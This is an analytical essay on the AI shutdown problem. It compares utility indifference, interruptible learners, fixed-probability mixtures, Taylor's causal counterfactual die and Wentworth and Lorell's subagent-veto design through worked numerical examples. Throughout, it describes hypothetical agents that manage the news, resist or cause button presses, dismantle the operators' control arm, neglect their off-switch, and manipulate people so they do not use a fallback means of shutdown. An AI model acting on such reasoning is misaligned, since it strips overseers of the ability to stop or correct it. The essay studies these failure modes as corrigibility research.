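The commenter has the stronger argument on the second and third desiderata. Bob would gain nothing by terrifying Alice after a setback, since his compensation already reflects the setback. This part of MIRI's objection holds against f(a₁) but not against a payment fixed when the button is pressed.

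The other part does carry over. Until the signal comes, Bob plans his route exactly as he would if the transmitter did not exist. If he hired an assistant to run ahead to the bridge, he would pay nothing extra for one with a radio. The two sides therefore disagree over the fourth desideratum, which the commenter's narrow problem leaves out. A designer who could maintain the whole switch from outside and prevent the agent from building other agents might be satisfied with Bob, but MIRI is concerned with agents that nobody could supervise so closely.

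Other readers in the thread under *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* questioned how much the failed attempts prove. One replied that *Corrigibility* considers only agents that behave like expected-utility maximisers, and that the arguments for this restriction are weak. Another thought that supporting MIRI's confidence would take something more like twenty papers, each weakening the assumptions in a different way. These are fair criticisms of the claim that the problem is hard in general, but they don't fix utility indifference. That method is meant for expected-utility maximisers, and its own mathematics shows that it gives them no incentive to keep the button working.

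The approach is still used. *Corrigibility Transformation* builds its modified goals from predictions of the reward an agent would get if it could prevent a change to its goals without penalty, which is closely related to the bonus in f(a₁).

### Learners that never come to expect an interruption

A learning rule can similarly make an agent act as if the button will never be pressed, without any correction term. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this effect in reinforcement learners, programs that learn from rewards by trial and error. They called a learner interruptible if people can force it to do nothing for a few steps without teaching it to avoid such interruptions.

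Arbital explains why Q-learning, a standard method, already has this property. A Q-learner values each situation by the best action available there. If people interrupt it, it learns that doing nothing earns little reward in that situation, but it does not lower the value of the situation itself, because that value is calculated as if it will take the best action next time. SARSA, another standard method, learns from the action the program actually took, so it may learn to avoid situations where interruptions happen.

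Suppose a robot can cross a room where its best action earns 10, but people interrupt it there half the time and it then earns nothing. Another room offers a safe 8. The Q-learner values the first room at 10 and keeps going there, while SARSA comes to value it at about 5 and goes to the other room. Orseau and Armstrong's remedy for SARSA is to update the program after an interruption as if it had carried on with its best action.

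The Q-learner does not avoid the interruption or prepare for it. If it could put down a fragile load before entering the room, at a small loss of reward, the rule would give it no reason to do so as a precaution against interruption. Orseau and Armstrong also assumed that the program cannot modify itself, so their result covers only whether it interferes with the button, not whether it would keep the button working.

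## Agents that give the press a fixed probability

An agent under utility indifference neglects its shutdown machinery because it acts as if the probability of a press is 0. One remedy is to fix this as-if probability at a higher value, say 0.25, whatever the agent does or learns. The agent can't gain by trying to change a fixed probability, so it should have no interest in whether people press the button. Because the probability is above zero, the agent should care whether it can still stop. Whether this works depends on how the agent treats a press as evidence about everything else.

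### The asteroid and the lottery ticket

Arbital gives the simplest version, which it calls "naive utility mixing". Until the agent sees a press, it ranks each action a by

0.75·E[U_N | a, no press] + 0.25·E[U_S | a, press]

The first term is the normal utility the agent expects if it takes action a and nobody presses the button. The second is the shutdown utility it expects if it takes a and somebody does. The weights stay at 0.75 and 0.25 whether the agent predicts a 1% or a 90% chance of a press. A misleading report that calms the programmers changes that prediction but not the weights, so the agent gains nothing from making a press less likely.

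Each expectation covers only the worlds in which the button ends up in the stated condition, but the agent can influence which worlds those are. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, which is very bad under U_N. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. The first term now covers only worlds in which the asteroid has missed, because those are the only worlds where the button stays unpressed.

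For example, if a safe planet is worth 100 under U_N, a ruined one is worth 0, and U_S ignores asteroids, the plan raises the first term from 0.75 to 75. The agent would give up as much as 99 of the 100 units to carry out the plan, even though the asteroid is as likely to hit as before. If U_S instead counts the impact as equally bad, the agent acts as if the plan cut the risk from 99% to 25%. Similarly, the agent would buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

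This is managing the news, as with the coin and the mechanical arm, and Arbital distinguishes it from simply wanting a press. An agent that switches from U_N to U_S without correction might see the asteroid coming and press the button because the prospect is less bad under U_S. An agent with the fixed mixture cannot move weight from U_N to U_S. It instead acts as if it could move the asteroid out of the worlds that count under U_N and into those that count under U_S.

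### Adding the best value from the other branch

*Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)* (So8res, 2014) announced the *Corrigibility* paper on LessWrong, and a commenter named Karl proposed a repair there. (So8res is the username of Nate Soares, the paper's first author.) Karl changed the compensation after a press to depend on the highest normal utility still attainable, given everything the agent has observed. Bob's payment in the London example works in roughly the same way. Karl's agent behaves like a U_N maximiser that expects to go on maximising U_N even after a press. It has no reason to manage the news or resist the button, but it also has no reason to maintain its shutdown machinery.

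Another commenter, lackofcheese, found a way to supply that reason. Soares and colleagues subtract the agent's shutdown prospects after a press, but lackofcheese added them when no press comes. This also makes the two cases equal, and the agent then gains from having good prospects. The first version used averages, and the agent maximised E[U_N | no press] + E[U_S | press], which is Arbital's mixture with equal weights. Karl pointed out that such an agent manages the news in both directions, because it has a reason to cause a press when events go badly for U_N and to prevent one when they go badly for U_S.

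The version that met this objection combines Karl's compensation with a constant, p, which the designers choose:

- If o shows no press, U(a₁, o, a₂) = (1 − p)·U_N(a₁, o, a₂) + p·max_b U_S(a₁, o, b).
- If o shows a press, U(a₁, o, a₂) = p·U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + (1 − p)·max_b U_N(a₁, o, b).

Here b ranges over the agent's available final actions, so max_b U_S(a₁, o, b) is the value of the best shutdown the agent can still carry out after taking a₁ and observing o.

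When the agent chooses a₂, only one term in each line depends on its choice: U_N if there was no press and U_S if there was. It therefore keeps working if there was no press and shuts down if there was. When it chooses a₁, it looks ahead to (1 − p) times the best available U_N plus p times the best available U_S, and this total has the same form in both lines. The agent may care a great deal about what it will observe, such as whether an asteroid has hit, but it doesn't care whether the observation counts as a press. It therefore prepares as if a press had probability p, even though it forecasts the press accurately.

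In the example of the coin and the arm, heads is worth 10 under U_N and tails is worth 0. Suppose p is 0.25 and the coin has no effect on the value of a shutdown. Under Arbital's mixture, the term for normal work is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 if the agent only watches the coin, and 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 if it builds the arm. Under lackofcheese's function, heads contributes 7.5 and tails contributes 0, even if the arm has pressed the button after tails. The average of the two is 3.75 with or without the arm, so the agent doesn't build it.

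Arbital also warns that fixing one probability while the rest follow the evidence could disrupt the agent's updating or its consistency over time. In the three-step model, lackofcheese's function avoids this because the constant p is part of the utility function, and the agent maximises expected utility as usual, using accurate probabilities.

### Keeping the machinery but not the button

By Theorem 6, an indifferent agent makes no effort to ensure that its cranes can stop, whereas the constant-p agent does. Suppose a precaution lowers the best available U_N by ε and prevents a loss of δ in the best available U_S. The constant-p agent takes the precaution whenever p·δ is greater than (1 − p)·ε. In the earlier example, the stop routine lowered normal utility by 1 and prevented damage of one million. With p at 0.25, the agent writes the routine because 250,000 is greater than 0.75.

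The agent's forecast of a press does not affect this comparison. At p = 0.25, the agent will give up as much as a third of δ, or about 333,000 units of normal work to prevent damage of one million, even if it correctly puts the chance of a press at one in a billion. An agent that acted on that forecast would give up no more than a thousandth of a unit. When a press is likely, the constant-p agent gives up too little. If the forecast is 90%, an agent that acted on it would give up as much as nine times δ, but the constant-p agent still stops at a third of δ.

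The same rule affects which projects the agent takes on. A half-finished building that would be dangerous to abandon lowers the best available U_S from the day work starts. If p is 0.25, the agent turns the project down when this loss in U_S is more than three times the project's gain in U_N, even if nobody is likely to interrupt the work.

This protection doesn't extend to the part of the switch that people use. The commenter V_V imagined that the programmers press the button with a remote-controlled robotic arm, and that an agent whose goal is to make paperclips takes the arm apart for material. So8res replied that this was the problem in Theorem 6, but lackofcheese's function solves that problem for the cranes but not for the arm. A crane without brakes makes a safe shutdown harder, which lowers the agent's utility. Losing the arm stops people from asking for a shutdown but doesn't make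 one harder to carry out, so the agent will take the arm apart for a single extra paperclip. V_V added that an agent might do this even with nothing to gain, since taking the arm apart wouldn't lower its utility.

After the battery in the wall button runs down, nobody can send the signal. The constant-p agent never replaces the battery, but it keeps the machinery that would respond to the signal in good order for years.

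To extend the function beyond three steps, So8res suggested a separate correction for every partial history, each calculated from what the agent expected at that point. But So8res thought a successor that had the same utility function, with the first agent's expectations written into it, would probably have a reason to exploit the first agent's mistakes. Bob has the same opportunity when he hears of a traffic jam before the device detects it. lackofcheese had a related worry that an agent with limited computing power, which can only estimate these quantities, might make the same kind of error repeatedly.

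### What a look is worth at a fixed p

The thread did not cover how much utility the agent would give up to look. This calculation is original but uses the earlier payoffs. Under U_N, continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, and under U_S the values are reversed. Let r be the predicted probability of a press, and suppose that looking lowers both utility functions by the same amount.

An agent that looks always chooses correctly and gets 10(1 − p) + 10p = 10. If it continues without looking and there has been a press, it loses the U_S part, 10p, but keeps the compensation of 10(1 − p). Its expected loss is 10rp. If it stops without looking and there has been no press, it loses 10(1 − p), for an expected loss of 10(1 − r)(1 − p). It would choose the smaller loss, so a look is worth

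10·min(r·p, (1 − r)(1 − p))

With r = 0.02 and p = 0.25, the constant-p agent would give up 0.05, while an agent with accurate beliefs and the original payoffs would give up 0.2. The constant-p agent discounts a missed press twice, once by the probability r that a press comes and again by the weight p it gives the mistake.

The value of the shutdown machinery is not discounted twice in this way. Without the machinery, the best available U_S is 0 whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent's expected utility is 7.5 instead of 10. The table sets p at 0.25 and, when valuing the machinery, assumes the agent can observe the button without losing utility.

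| Predicted press probability r | Look, accurate beliefs | Look, p = 0.25 | Machinery, accurate beliefs | Machinery, p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 9.5 | 2.5 |

At r = 0.02, the agent values its shutdown machinery fifty times as highly as a look at the button. Even if it can't look at all, the machinery is still worth 2.45 to it, whereas an agent with accurate beliefs would consider the machinery worthless in that position. This is because the term max_b counts the best shutdown the agent *could* carry out. A sensor makes the agent more likely to shut down at the right time, but doesn't add to what it could do. The agent will therefore maintain its shutdown machinery and pay almost no attention to whether anyone wants it to stop. It does value the receivers in the cranes, because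 a crane that can't receive the agent's command spoils the best available shutdown.

Even when the stakes are higher, this agent values looking less than an agent with accurate beliefs does. If continuing after a press is worth −90 under U_S instead of 0, then when r = 0.02, looking is worth 0.5 to this agent and 2 to the one with accurate beliefs.

The agent also ignores weak evidence of a press. When it is uncertain, it continues as long as r + p is below 1, so with p at 0.25 it stops only when it thinks the chance of a press is above 75%. Suppose the forecast is 0.02 and a sensor that is right 98.5% of the time reports a press. The agent correctly puts the probability of a press at about 57%, which is below 75%, so it keeps working. The function therefore no longer meets the first desideratum when the sensor is imperfect.

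The agent also keeps some motive to influence the button when looking reduces its payoff. At r = 0.5, an agent that can't look expects 8.75, or 10 if it disables the button first, so it would give up as much as 1.25 to disable it. That is a quarter of what an agent with accurate beliefs would give up.

A higher p gives the agent more reason to watch its off-switch. At r = 0.02, looking is worth 0.1 if p is 0.5 and 0.18 if p is 0.9. But at p = 0.9, normal work has a weight of only one tenth, and an agent that can't look shuts down once the chance of a press exceeds 10%.

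### Choosing p means choosing a scale

So8res observed that the designers don't need p at all. Giving U_S twice the weight of U_N has the same effect as weighting them equally and doubling every value of U_S. So an agent with p = 0.25 and a tripled U_S will make the same choices as one with p = 0.5 and the original U_S.

This follows from what a utility function is. As Soares and colleagues note, multiplying all its values by a positive number, or adding a constant, doesn't change the agent's preferences. The units matter only when someone combines two functions. In the simple combination of U_N and U_S, the wrong scale makes the agent seek or resist a press. With a constant p and a free look, it makes the agent do too much or too little upkeep, which is a milder fault.

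Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, a note from a MIRI workshop, treat the general case of an agent unsure which of several sets of preferences to follow. They define the "loudness" of each set as its prior probability times the difference between its best and worst utilities, rescaled so that the loudnesses add up to 1. They show that the probability and the scale affect the agent's choices only through this number. For example, an agent might give even odds to two goals, making paperclips (with utilities from 0 to 30) and making staples (with utilities from 0 to 10). The loudnesses are 0.75 and 0.25, and the agent acts as it would if both utilities ranged from 0 to 1 and it thought paperclips three times as likely to be right.

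A p of 0.25 is a loudness in this sense. In choosing it, the designers decide how much normal work a failed shutdown is worth, so although it looks like a forecast, no record of actual presses could show that it is too high or too low. Fallenstein and Stiennon doubt that there is always a natural way to compare the strength of two sets of preferences. The same choice appears in *a shutdown problem proposal*, a later plan for an agent made up of several subagents, each with a veto. Its designers must choose how much "bargaining power" to give the subagent that wants shutdown and the one that wants normal work. One reader could not see what bargaining power meant if each subagent already had a veto.

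Even a well-chosen scale may not suit every decision. lackofcheese gives the example of an AI that decides it must take over the world to save it. It starts to build an army of subagents and concludes that making them obey shutdown commands isn't worth the added risk of failure. A larger gain under U_N outweighs U_S more easily, and the decisions with the largest gains are also the most dangerous.

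Suppose p is 0.25, and a stop routine for a delivery robot lowers U_N by 1 and prevents a loss of 10 under U_S. The agent weighs an expected gain of 2.5 against an expected loss of 0.75 and writes the routine. For the army, U_N has a million units at stake, and a stop routine raises the risk of failure by one percentage point, an expected loss of 10,000. If U_S rates an army that can't be stopped at −10,000, the agent weighs a gain of 2,500 against a loss of 7,500 and leaves the routine out. The designers could multiply U_S by ten so that the agent writes the army's routine, but the agent would then give up as much as 33 units of work to make one delivery robot stoppable, up from 3.3. If the robot's work is worth only 20, the agent would rather not build it than build it without a stop routine.

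lackofcheese thought a well-designed U_S could solve this by penalising large failures much more than small ones, and So8res agreed that making U_S fit well with U_N is hard. The solution asks a lot of the designers. They have to guess how much a U_N they don't trust will think is at stake in plans they haven't foreseen. If U_N has an upper limit, they can set the penalty for an army that can't be stopped above anything the agent could gain. If it has none, some plan will always be attractive enough to outweigh the penalty.

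### Deals that pay only if the press does not count

Soares (So8res) rewrote lackofcheese's function, replacing the best available values with do(·). After a press, the agent gets U_S plus the normal utility it would expect under do(no press). Without a press, it gets U_N plus the shutdown utility it would expect under do(press). Soares thought this met all five desiderata, but he had little confidence in it because MIRI had taken some time to notice the problem of managing the news in its own first version. Someone in the thread soon found a fault in the rewritten function.

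Stuart Armstrong found this problem by offering the agent a deal. He called it blackmail, though he doubted that was the right word, and it is closer to a bad bet. Suppose somebody is certain to press the button, the agent's second action makes no difference, and U_N is 0 unless the agent accepts. The deal takes 1 unit of U_N now and returns 2 if the agent does not observe a press. The agent does observe one, so accepting is worth −1 and it refuses. Suppose instead that the deal returns 2 if the observation *does not count* as a press. Under do(no press), the observation doesn't count as one, so the agent calculates −1 + 2 = +1 and accepts. But the press really does count, so the agent loses 1.

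The press doesn't have to be certain. If its probability is 0.9, the second deal loses 0.8 on average, but the agent still values it at +1.

lackofcheese's version, with the best available values, resists both wordings. It takes the observation as given, and after a press the 2 units have not arrived. But it is open to a third deal, constructed here for comparison, which takes 1 unit now and returns 2 if the agent keeps working after a press. Keeping working is one of the actions available after a press, so the best available U_N rises to +1 and the agent accepts. Then the press comes, and the agent shuts down and never collects.

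Soares tried to repair the do(·) version by splitting the observation into a flag that reads "press" or "no press" and everything else the agent sees, including people who appear to be pressing the button. The intervention changes only the flag. The agent now refuses a deal that rewards it if people don't press the button, because it still believes they pressed even when the flag is set to "no press". But it still accepts a deal that rewards it if the flag reads "no press", and Soares conceded that this is a problem. The agent cares about an imaginary world in which people press the button and the flag fails to register it, so anyone can exploit the agent by promising it great things in that world.

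The obvious next step is to make the agent act as if nobody else could observe the flag or base a decision on it. So8res thought this would be very difficult to set up and an ugly patch even if it worked. The assumption would also be false in most real settings, since a trader can learn the flag's value by watching whether the machine stops. Armstrong considered a rule against deals that exist only because of a quirk in the agent's algorithm. He found it too rigid and wondered whether a probabilistic version might do better.

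## Agents that treat the button as cut off from its causes

The function that Soares rewrote compares what an agent expects under do(press) and do(no press), but it does not describe a mechanism that could press the button without a cause. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Jessica Taylor, 2016) describes one that comes close. This design gives the agent a reason to watch the button and keep its own brakes working, but Taylor also found two serious faults in it.

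### The three-sided die

Before the moment when people can press the button, a hidden three-sided die lands on one of its sides:

- Side a has a tiny probability, ε. An invisible mechanism then holds the button up, however hard people push it.
- Side b has the same tiny probability. The mechanism then pulls the button down, even if nobody touches it.
- The blank side has the remaining probability, 1 − 2ε. The mechanism does nothing, and the button goes down only if someone pushes it.

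The agent can see the button but never the die. Its utility is

U = q·[a]·U_N + (1 − q)·[b]·U_S

Here [a] is 1 if the die lands on a and 0 otherwise, [b] is defined the same way for b, and the designers choose the constant q between 0 and 1. The die almost always lands on its blank side, in which case the agent gets 0 whatever it does, so the agent plans only for the other two sides.

Suppose ε is one in a million, people press the button 2% of the time, and the agent sees the button go down. The die can't have landed on a. The agent can work out that a person almost certainly pressed the button, with only about a one in 20,000 chance that the mechanism pulled it down. But its actions affect its utility only if the mechanism did it, so it maximises U_S and shuts down. It does this even when a person pressed the button, because it can't tell the two cases apart. If the button stays up, only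 side a can matter, so the agent maximises U_N.

The die imitates do(·) because nothing influences how it lands, so what the mechanism does is no evidence of what people want. Apart from the constant factor ε, the agent's expected utility is

q·E[U_N | do(no press)] + (1 − q)·E[U_S | do(press)]

This is Arbital's mixture with do(·) in place of ordinary conditioning, and the as-if press probability is 1 − q. The change defeats the asteroid plan. If the agent commits to pressing the button when the asteroid hits, then on side a the asteroid still hits 99% of the time, and the button's state doesn't change. The agent also gains nothing by calming or alarming the programmers, because on sides a and b their pushing makes no difference. Taylor concluded that the agent has no reason to push the button or to stop anyone else from pushing it. When q is very close to 1, the design becomes a variant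 of utility indifference.

### What the agent gives up for a look

Taylor predicted that the agent would gather resources before the button press and put off important decisions until afterwards, because of the value of information. The post does not quantify that value. The calculation here is this report's own and uses the earlier 10-and-0 payoffs, assuming that looking lowers both functions by the same amount.

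An agent that looks will continue if the button is up and stop if it is down, so it gets 10 either way. An agent that continues without looking expects 10q, and one that stops without looking expects 10(1 − q). A perfect look is therefore worth 10·min(q, 1 − q), which is 5 when q is 1/2. This value doesn't depend on the predicted probability of a press. With a prediction of 2%, this agent will still sacrifice up to 5 to look, whereas an agent with accurate beliefs would sacrifice up to 0.2.

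With a free look, the shutdown machinery is worth 10(1 − q). The table compares the designs when the predicted press probability is 0.02.

| Design | Value of a perfect look | Value of machinery with a free look |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Constant p = 0.25 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| Taylor's die, q = 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Taylor's die, q = 0.5 | 5 | 5 |

The constant-p agent values its brakes far more than looking at the button. Taylor's agent with the same weights values both equally, because a quarter of what matters to it happens in worlds where the button is already pressed.

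Taylor's agent will also act on poor evidence. The earlier sensor that was right 95% of the time had no value to an agent with accurate beliefs, but it is worth 4.5 to Taylor's agent at q = 1/2. When that sensor reports a press, the agent treats the press as 95% certain and shuts down. If people press the button 2% of the time, the agent will shut down nearly 7% of the time, mostly when no one has pressed it. Many designers would accept this, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed press, but they would need to know about it first.

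The tendency to delay loses more value. Suppose people can press the button only at noon, and the agent has a job that it can't safely abandon once it has begun. Starting at dawn is worth 10 under U_N and 0 under U_S. Waiting until noon is worth 10 under U_S but loses some of the 10 under U_N. At q = 1/2, the agent waits even if waiting loses almost all of the 10, while an agent that accurately predicted a press with probability 2% would wait only if it lost no more than about 0.2. At q = 0.75, the agent waits only if it loses no more than a third of the 10. At q = 0.98, it is as prompt as the accurate agent, but looking at the button is then worth only 0.2 to it as well, because q determines both how closely the agent watches the button and how much work it will sacrifice in case of a press.

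People may want a machine they might need to correct to put off irreversible steps. Gathering resources is less welcome. Money and computing power are useful for both goals in many pairs, so an agent that doesn't yet know which of two goals it will follow can prepare for either by accumulating them.

### Where the agent counts the loss from looking

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, generalised Taylor's die. Their method needs two events whose probability the agent can't influence. Whatever the agent does, the first can never be more probable than a press, and the second can never be more probable than no press. The agent must also never be able to rule out both. It then receives the shutdown reward only if the first event happens and the normal reward only if the second does. Sides b and a of the die meet these conditions, and many ordinary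 events may too.

Their example is a robot that gives out wristbands at a concert to mark people as old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without one. It also loses 1 if it asks for identification, or if a human inspector, who checks 1% of the crowd at random, finds that it has misjudged someone. People's looks correctly indicate their age two times in three. The robot would earn about 0.5 per person on average if it gave wristbands only to people who looked old enough, but it earns 0.99 by giving them to everyone.

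Armstrong and O'Rourke fixed this by counting only drinks given to people the human inspector had checked, as a gain if their identification was valid and a loss if it was not. A wristband has no effect on a person's age, so the robot now gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes to be adults.

This robot looks by asking for identification, and on these figures it will never ask. It loses a full point each time it asks, while the drinks and the risk of a penalty matter only for the 1% of people whom the inspector checks. Taylor's formula avoids this problem because all of U_N and U_S, including the effort of looking, counts only when the die lands on a or b. If the designers instead subtracted the effort of running a camera in every world, the agent would give up no more than 5ε to look when q = 1/2. With ε at one in a million, that is five millionths of a unit, so the agent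 would leave the camera off.

### Bad bets

Taylor first objects that the agent acts as if the button's position had nothing to do with whether people push it. The two are unrelated on sides a and b, but they match perfectly on the blank side, which the agent gives no weight.

Anyone with ordinary beliefs can profit from this. Suppose, with invented figures, that money is equally useful under U_N and U_S, and that a trader trains a camera on the button. The trader takes a stake of 1 and promises to return 3 if the button stays up when somebody pushes it or goes down when nobody does. At q = 1/2, the agent acts as if the chance of such a mismatch were one half, whatever its forecast of a push, so it values the bet at a gain of 0.5 and accepts. It does so even though its model of the world is accurate and it knows that the bet pays out only once in a million rounds, and the trader can offer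 the same bet again the next day.

Armstrong's deal, described earlier, exploits the same weakness in Soares's function. The agent can stake anything it controls, including equipment that other people depend on, so the loss can be more than an inefficiency.

### Suppressing resistance after a failed press

Taylor credits the second objection to Yudkowsky. If people push the button and it stays up, they will try to stop the agent in some other way, for example with bombs. The agent cares about U_N only in worlds where the button stays up, and in some of those worlds people have just tried to press it and are about to use bombs. The agent therefore prefers a policy that stops them from using the bombs, for instance by manipulating them psychologically.

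In an invented example, normal work is worth 100 if nobody interferes and 0 if people bomb the agent. People push the button half the time, and always bomb the agent if the button sticks. On side a, the agent expects 50. If it first persuades people to accept a stuck button calmly, it expects 100, minus whatever it loses by persuading them. At q = 1/2, it would give up as much as 25 under both functions to persuade them. An agent with accurate beliefs about a button that sticks once in a million presses would give up less than a ten-thousandth of a unit.

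The real button would almost certainly have worked, so the agent is preparing for an event that hardly ever happens, but its preparations still affect people. People who have learned not to fight a machine that ignores its off-switch have lost their second line of defence, which they would need if the switch ever failed for an ordinary reason, such as a broken wire.

Taylor considered telling people not to use bombs if the button failed, but thought this brittle and unrealistic. Taylor attributed both problems to ignoring nearly all of the actual probability, which leaves the agent with strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions. Taylor thought it would be better to find a form of indifference that doesn't use causal counterfactuals, but was unsure whether one exists.

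### Two subagents with a veto each

John Wentworth and David Lorell's 2024 post, *a shutdown problem proposal*, builds a design on the same counterfactuals. It divides the agent into two subagents that must agree on every action. If either refuses, the agent takes a default action the designers fixed in advance. The first subagent maximises E[U_N | do(unpressed)] and the second maximises E[U_S | do(pressed)], both given what the agent has observed. Both know how the world works, but each plans as if the button will end up in its preferred position without anything causing it to. The setting is otherwise the three-step model.

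Wentworth and Lorell made three claims for it. The first is that the subagents will bet all their influence on whether people press the button. The first subagent offers to follow the second's wishes if people press it, in exchange for full control if they don't. Both accept because each acts as if it is certain to win the bet, and the whole agent then pursues the right goal whether or not people press the button.

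The second claim is that the first action must be at least as good as the default by the standards of both subagents. The agent would not build a machine that pursues U_N and ignores shutdown, because this would presumably leave the second subagent worse off than the default, and that subagent would veto it. The agent would give the heavy machinery its stop routine for the same reason.

The third claim is that the agent won't try to influence the button, since neither subagent believes that anything can influence it. Wentworth and Lorell were least confident of this claim, because bets with outsiders might bring back a motive to influence the button.

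Such an agent has a reason to look at its button because its subagents can't settle their bet without looking. Each subagent acts as if it already knows what it will see, and by Good's theorem a look is worth nothing to an agent in that position on its own. In an original calculation with the 10-and-0 payoffs, the fairest agreement they can reach without looking is to toss a coin between continuing and stopping, and each expects 5. If they look, each expects 10, because the first expects to see the button up and the second expects to see it down. Each would therefore give up as much as 5 for the look, so two subagents that are certain of opposite things value it as much as Taylor's agent does at q = 1/2, when it has no idea what it will see.

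The default action can spoil this. If the default is to do nothing, and that already gives the second subagent its full 10, the subagent has nothing to gain from a look and will veto one that reduces its reward even slightly. It would veto everything else too. Wentworth and Lorell noted that, in general, U_S must rate something above doing nothing, or the agent will never act. One commenter suggested adding an action whose only effect is to give the second subagent one more unit of reward, so that it would have something to bargain for. Another commenter thought choosing a good default was almost certainly as hard as the original problem.

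### Bargaining and vetoes

The proposal leaves open how the subagents reach agreement. In a comment, one reader argued that a subagent with a veto could demand its proportional share of the gains and threaten to block everything until it got that share. The threat might well work, depending on what each subagent expects of the other. The reader considered measuring bargaining power in computing time, making vetoes fail at random, and giving the subagents beliefs under which threats seem to gain them nothing, but found fault with each remedy.

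In *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, A.H. (2024) tried a standard bargaining rule that picks the option with the highest product of the two parties' utilities, so the agent maximises U_N × U_S. A.H. sets U_S to zero if the agent ignores a press, which makes the product zero, so the agent obeys. But it still has a motive to influence the button. Suppose a day's work is worth 0.8 under U_N if the agent finishes it and 0.5 if it shuts down halfway, and U_S is 1 for a proper shutdown. If U_S is 0.5 when nobody presses the button, the product is 0.5 with a press and 0.4 without, so the agent prefers a press. If U_S is instead 0.7 when nobody presses the button, the product without a press rises to 0.56, so the agent prefers to prevent one. These invented numbers reproduce the pattern of Theorems 1 and 2. Wentworth replied that the proposal was missing the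 do() operators, which remove the motive to manipulate the button.

A dispute in the comments on the original proposal supports that reply. A commenter imagined that somebody has entered the agent in a lottery. In three equally likely cases, people press the button, people leave it alone, or the agent wins and gains control of the button. Winning is worth 6 to the first subagent and −6 to the second, and everything else is worth 0. If the agent plans to press the button after winning, the first subagent's expected value given that the button isn't pressed is 0, and the second's given that it is pressed is −3. If the agent plans to leave the button alone after winning, these values rise to 3 and 0. Both subagents prefer the second plan, so the agent manipulates the button.

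Wentworth replied that these are ordinary conditional expectations. Under do(·), the chance of winning stays at one third whatever happens to the button, so the first subagent expects 2 and the second −2 under either plan. The commenter agreed that the objection relied on ordinary conditioning. The objection is an instance of the managing-the-news problem, which do(·) removes here as it did in the asteroid case.

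Another commenter asked whether the veto would prevent long-term investment. Suppose an investment loses 1 now and returns 10 at every later step. The second subagent is sure that shutdown comes next, so it counts only the loss. Wentworth replied that this depends on U_S, since a loss under U_N may not be a loss under U_S. This seems right for an investment of money. If the investment is a building that would be dangerous to abandon half-finished, U_S will probably count starting it as a loss, and the veto will block it, as the designers want.

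Wentworth also explained that if the subagents combine into something like a single expected-utility maximiser, its probability for the button mostly reflects their relative bargaining power, whatever the evidence about a press. In the terms used here, bargaining power is the as-if press probability. Wentworth and Lorell suggested giving most of the bargaining power to the subagent for normal work, so that people can see how the system behaves when it mostly pursues U_N. They don't mention that this also makes looking at the button less valuable. If the bargain amounts to weights of 0.95 and 0.05, a look is worth only 0.5.

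### A button that people can press at any time

The opening bet causes a problem when there are only two subagents and many chances to press the button. A commenter pointed out that if nobody presses it in the first round, the subagent for normal work could take control permanently. That subagent would then have no use for the button and might destroy it.

The proposal's own extension helps here by using one subagent for each time at which people might first press the button, and one more for the case in which they never do. The subagent for Wednesday plans as if the button will stay up on Monday and Tuesday and go down on Wednesday. It won't agree to give up its influence if nobody presses the button on Monday, because it is sure that nobody will.

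The arrangement also affects how closely the agent watches. Suppose there are 30 days and 31 subagents with equal weight, and treat each day as a separate round with the 10-and-0 payoffs. On the first day, only one of the 31 expects a press, and by the same calculation as before a look is worth about 0.32. Each day that passes without a press, the subagent that expected one that day drops out. On the last day two remain, one expecting a press and one not, and a look is worth 5. The agent therefore watches more closely towards the end of the month, even if people are no more likely to press the button then. The designers could correct this by giving the later subagents less weight.

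Wentworth and Lorell hoped to go further and assign a subagent to every sequence of instructions that people might give. One commenter objected that the number of subagents would grow exponentially, so even if each were unlikely to veto, at least one almost certainly would. If 1,000 subagents each had an independent 1% chance of objecting, all of them would agree about once in 23,000 attempts. The same commenter thought the design might plausibly work for shutdown alone. Another reader noted that subagents for neighbouring moments want nearly the same things, so their vetoes would seldom be independent.

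### Bets with outsiders

Taylor, commenting as jessicata, pointed out that this agent too would bet that the button was independent of the people pressing it, and could lose money to anyone who knew otherwise. Wentworth did not think this ruled the design out, since a corrigible agent will probably have to be inefficient in some ways. Another reader disagreed, arguing that a good solution should not make the agent worse at its job by having it act on false beliefs. The fifth original desideratum supports this objection, because an agent that loses money to traders is not maximising U_N in all other respects.

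Wentworth's first idea for a fix was to add a third subagent that uses the true model of the world and cares only about making money in the agent's internal betting. It would take the other side of foolish bets until the agent's probabilities became sensible. Wentworth did not yet have an argument about whether this subagent would also bring back a motive to influence the button.

There is reason to fear that it would, because a trader that has bet on a press makes money if it can cause one, and unlike the other two subagents it knows that it can. The repair may also remove the agent's interest in its switch. If the trader moves the as-if probability to an accurate forecast of 2%, a look is worth only 0.2 again. The agent's willingness to accept bad bets and its willingness to watch a button that is unlikely to be pressed both come from the gap between the as-if and the predicted probability,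 so it is hard to see how to remove the first and keep the second.

### Before and after the cut

In a causal graph, do(·) cuts every arrow into a variable and leaves the arrows out of it. These agents reason as if the arrows into the button were cut in this way. The people, their reasons for pressing the button, and the door to its room come before the cut. Anything that carries a press onwards comes after it, including the sensor, the wires, the stop routine and the receivers in the cranes. These agents will make sacrifices to preserve the parts after the cut, but not the parts before it.

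Wentworth confirmed both halves of this in the comments. Asked about copies of the agent, Wentworth said that both subagents want an accurate reading of the button, because each expects the reading to favour it. They would interfere with the signal only to make it more accurate. Wentworth also agreed that the second subagent would not veto the button's removal. According to the proposal, the agent doesn't maintain the button or protect its operators, and wouldn't particularly care if a side effect of its work killed them.

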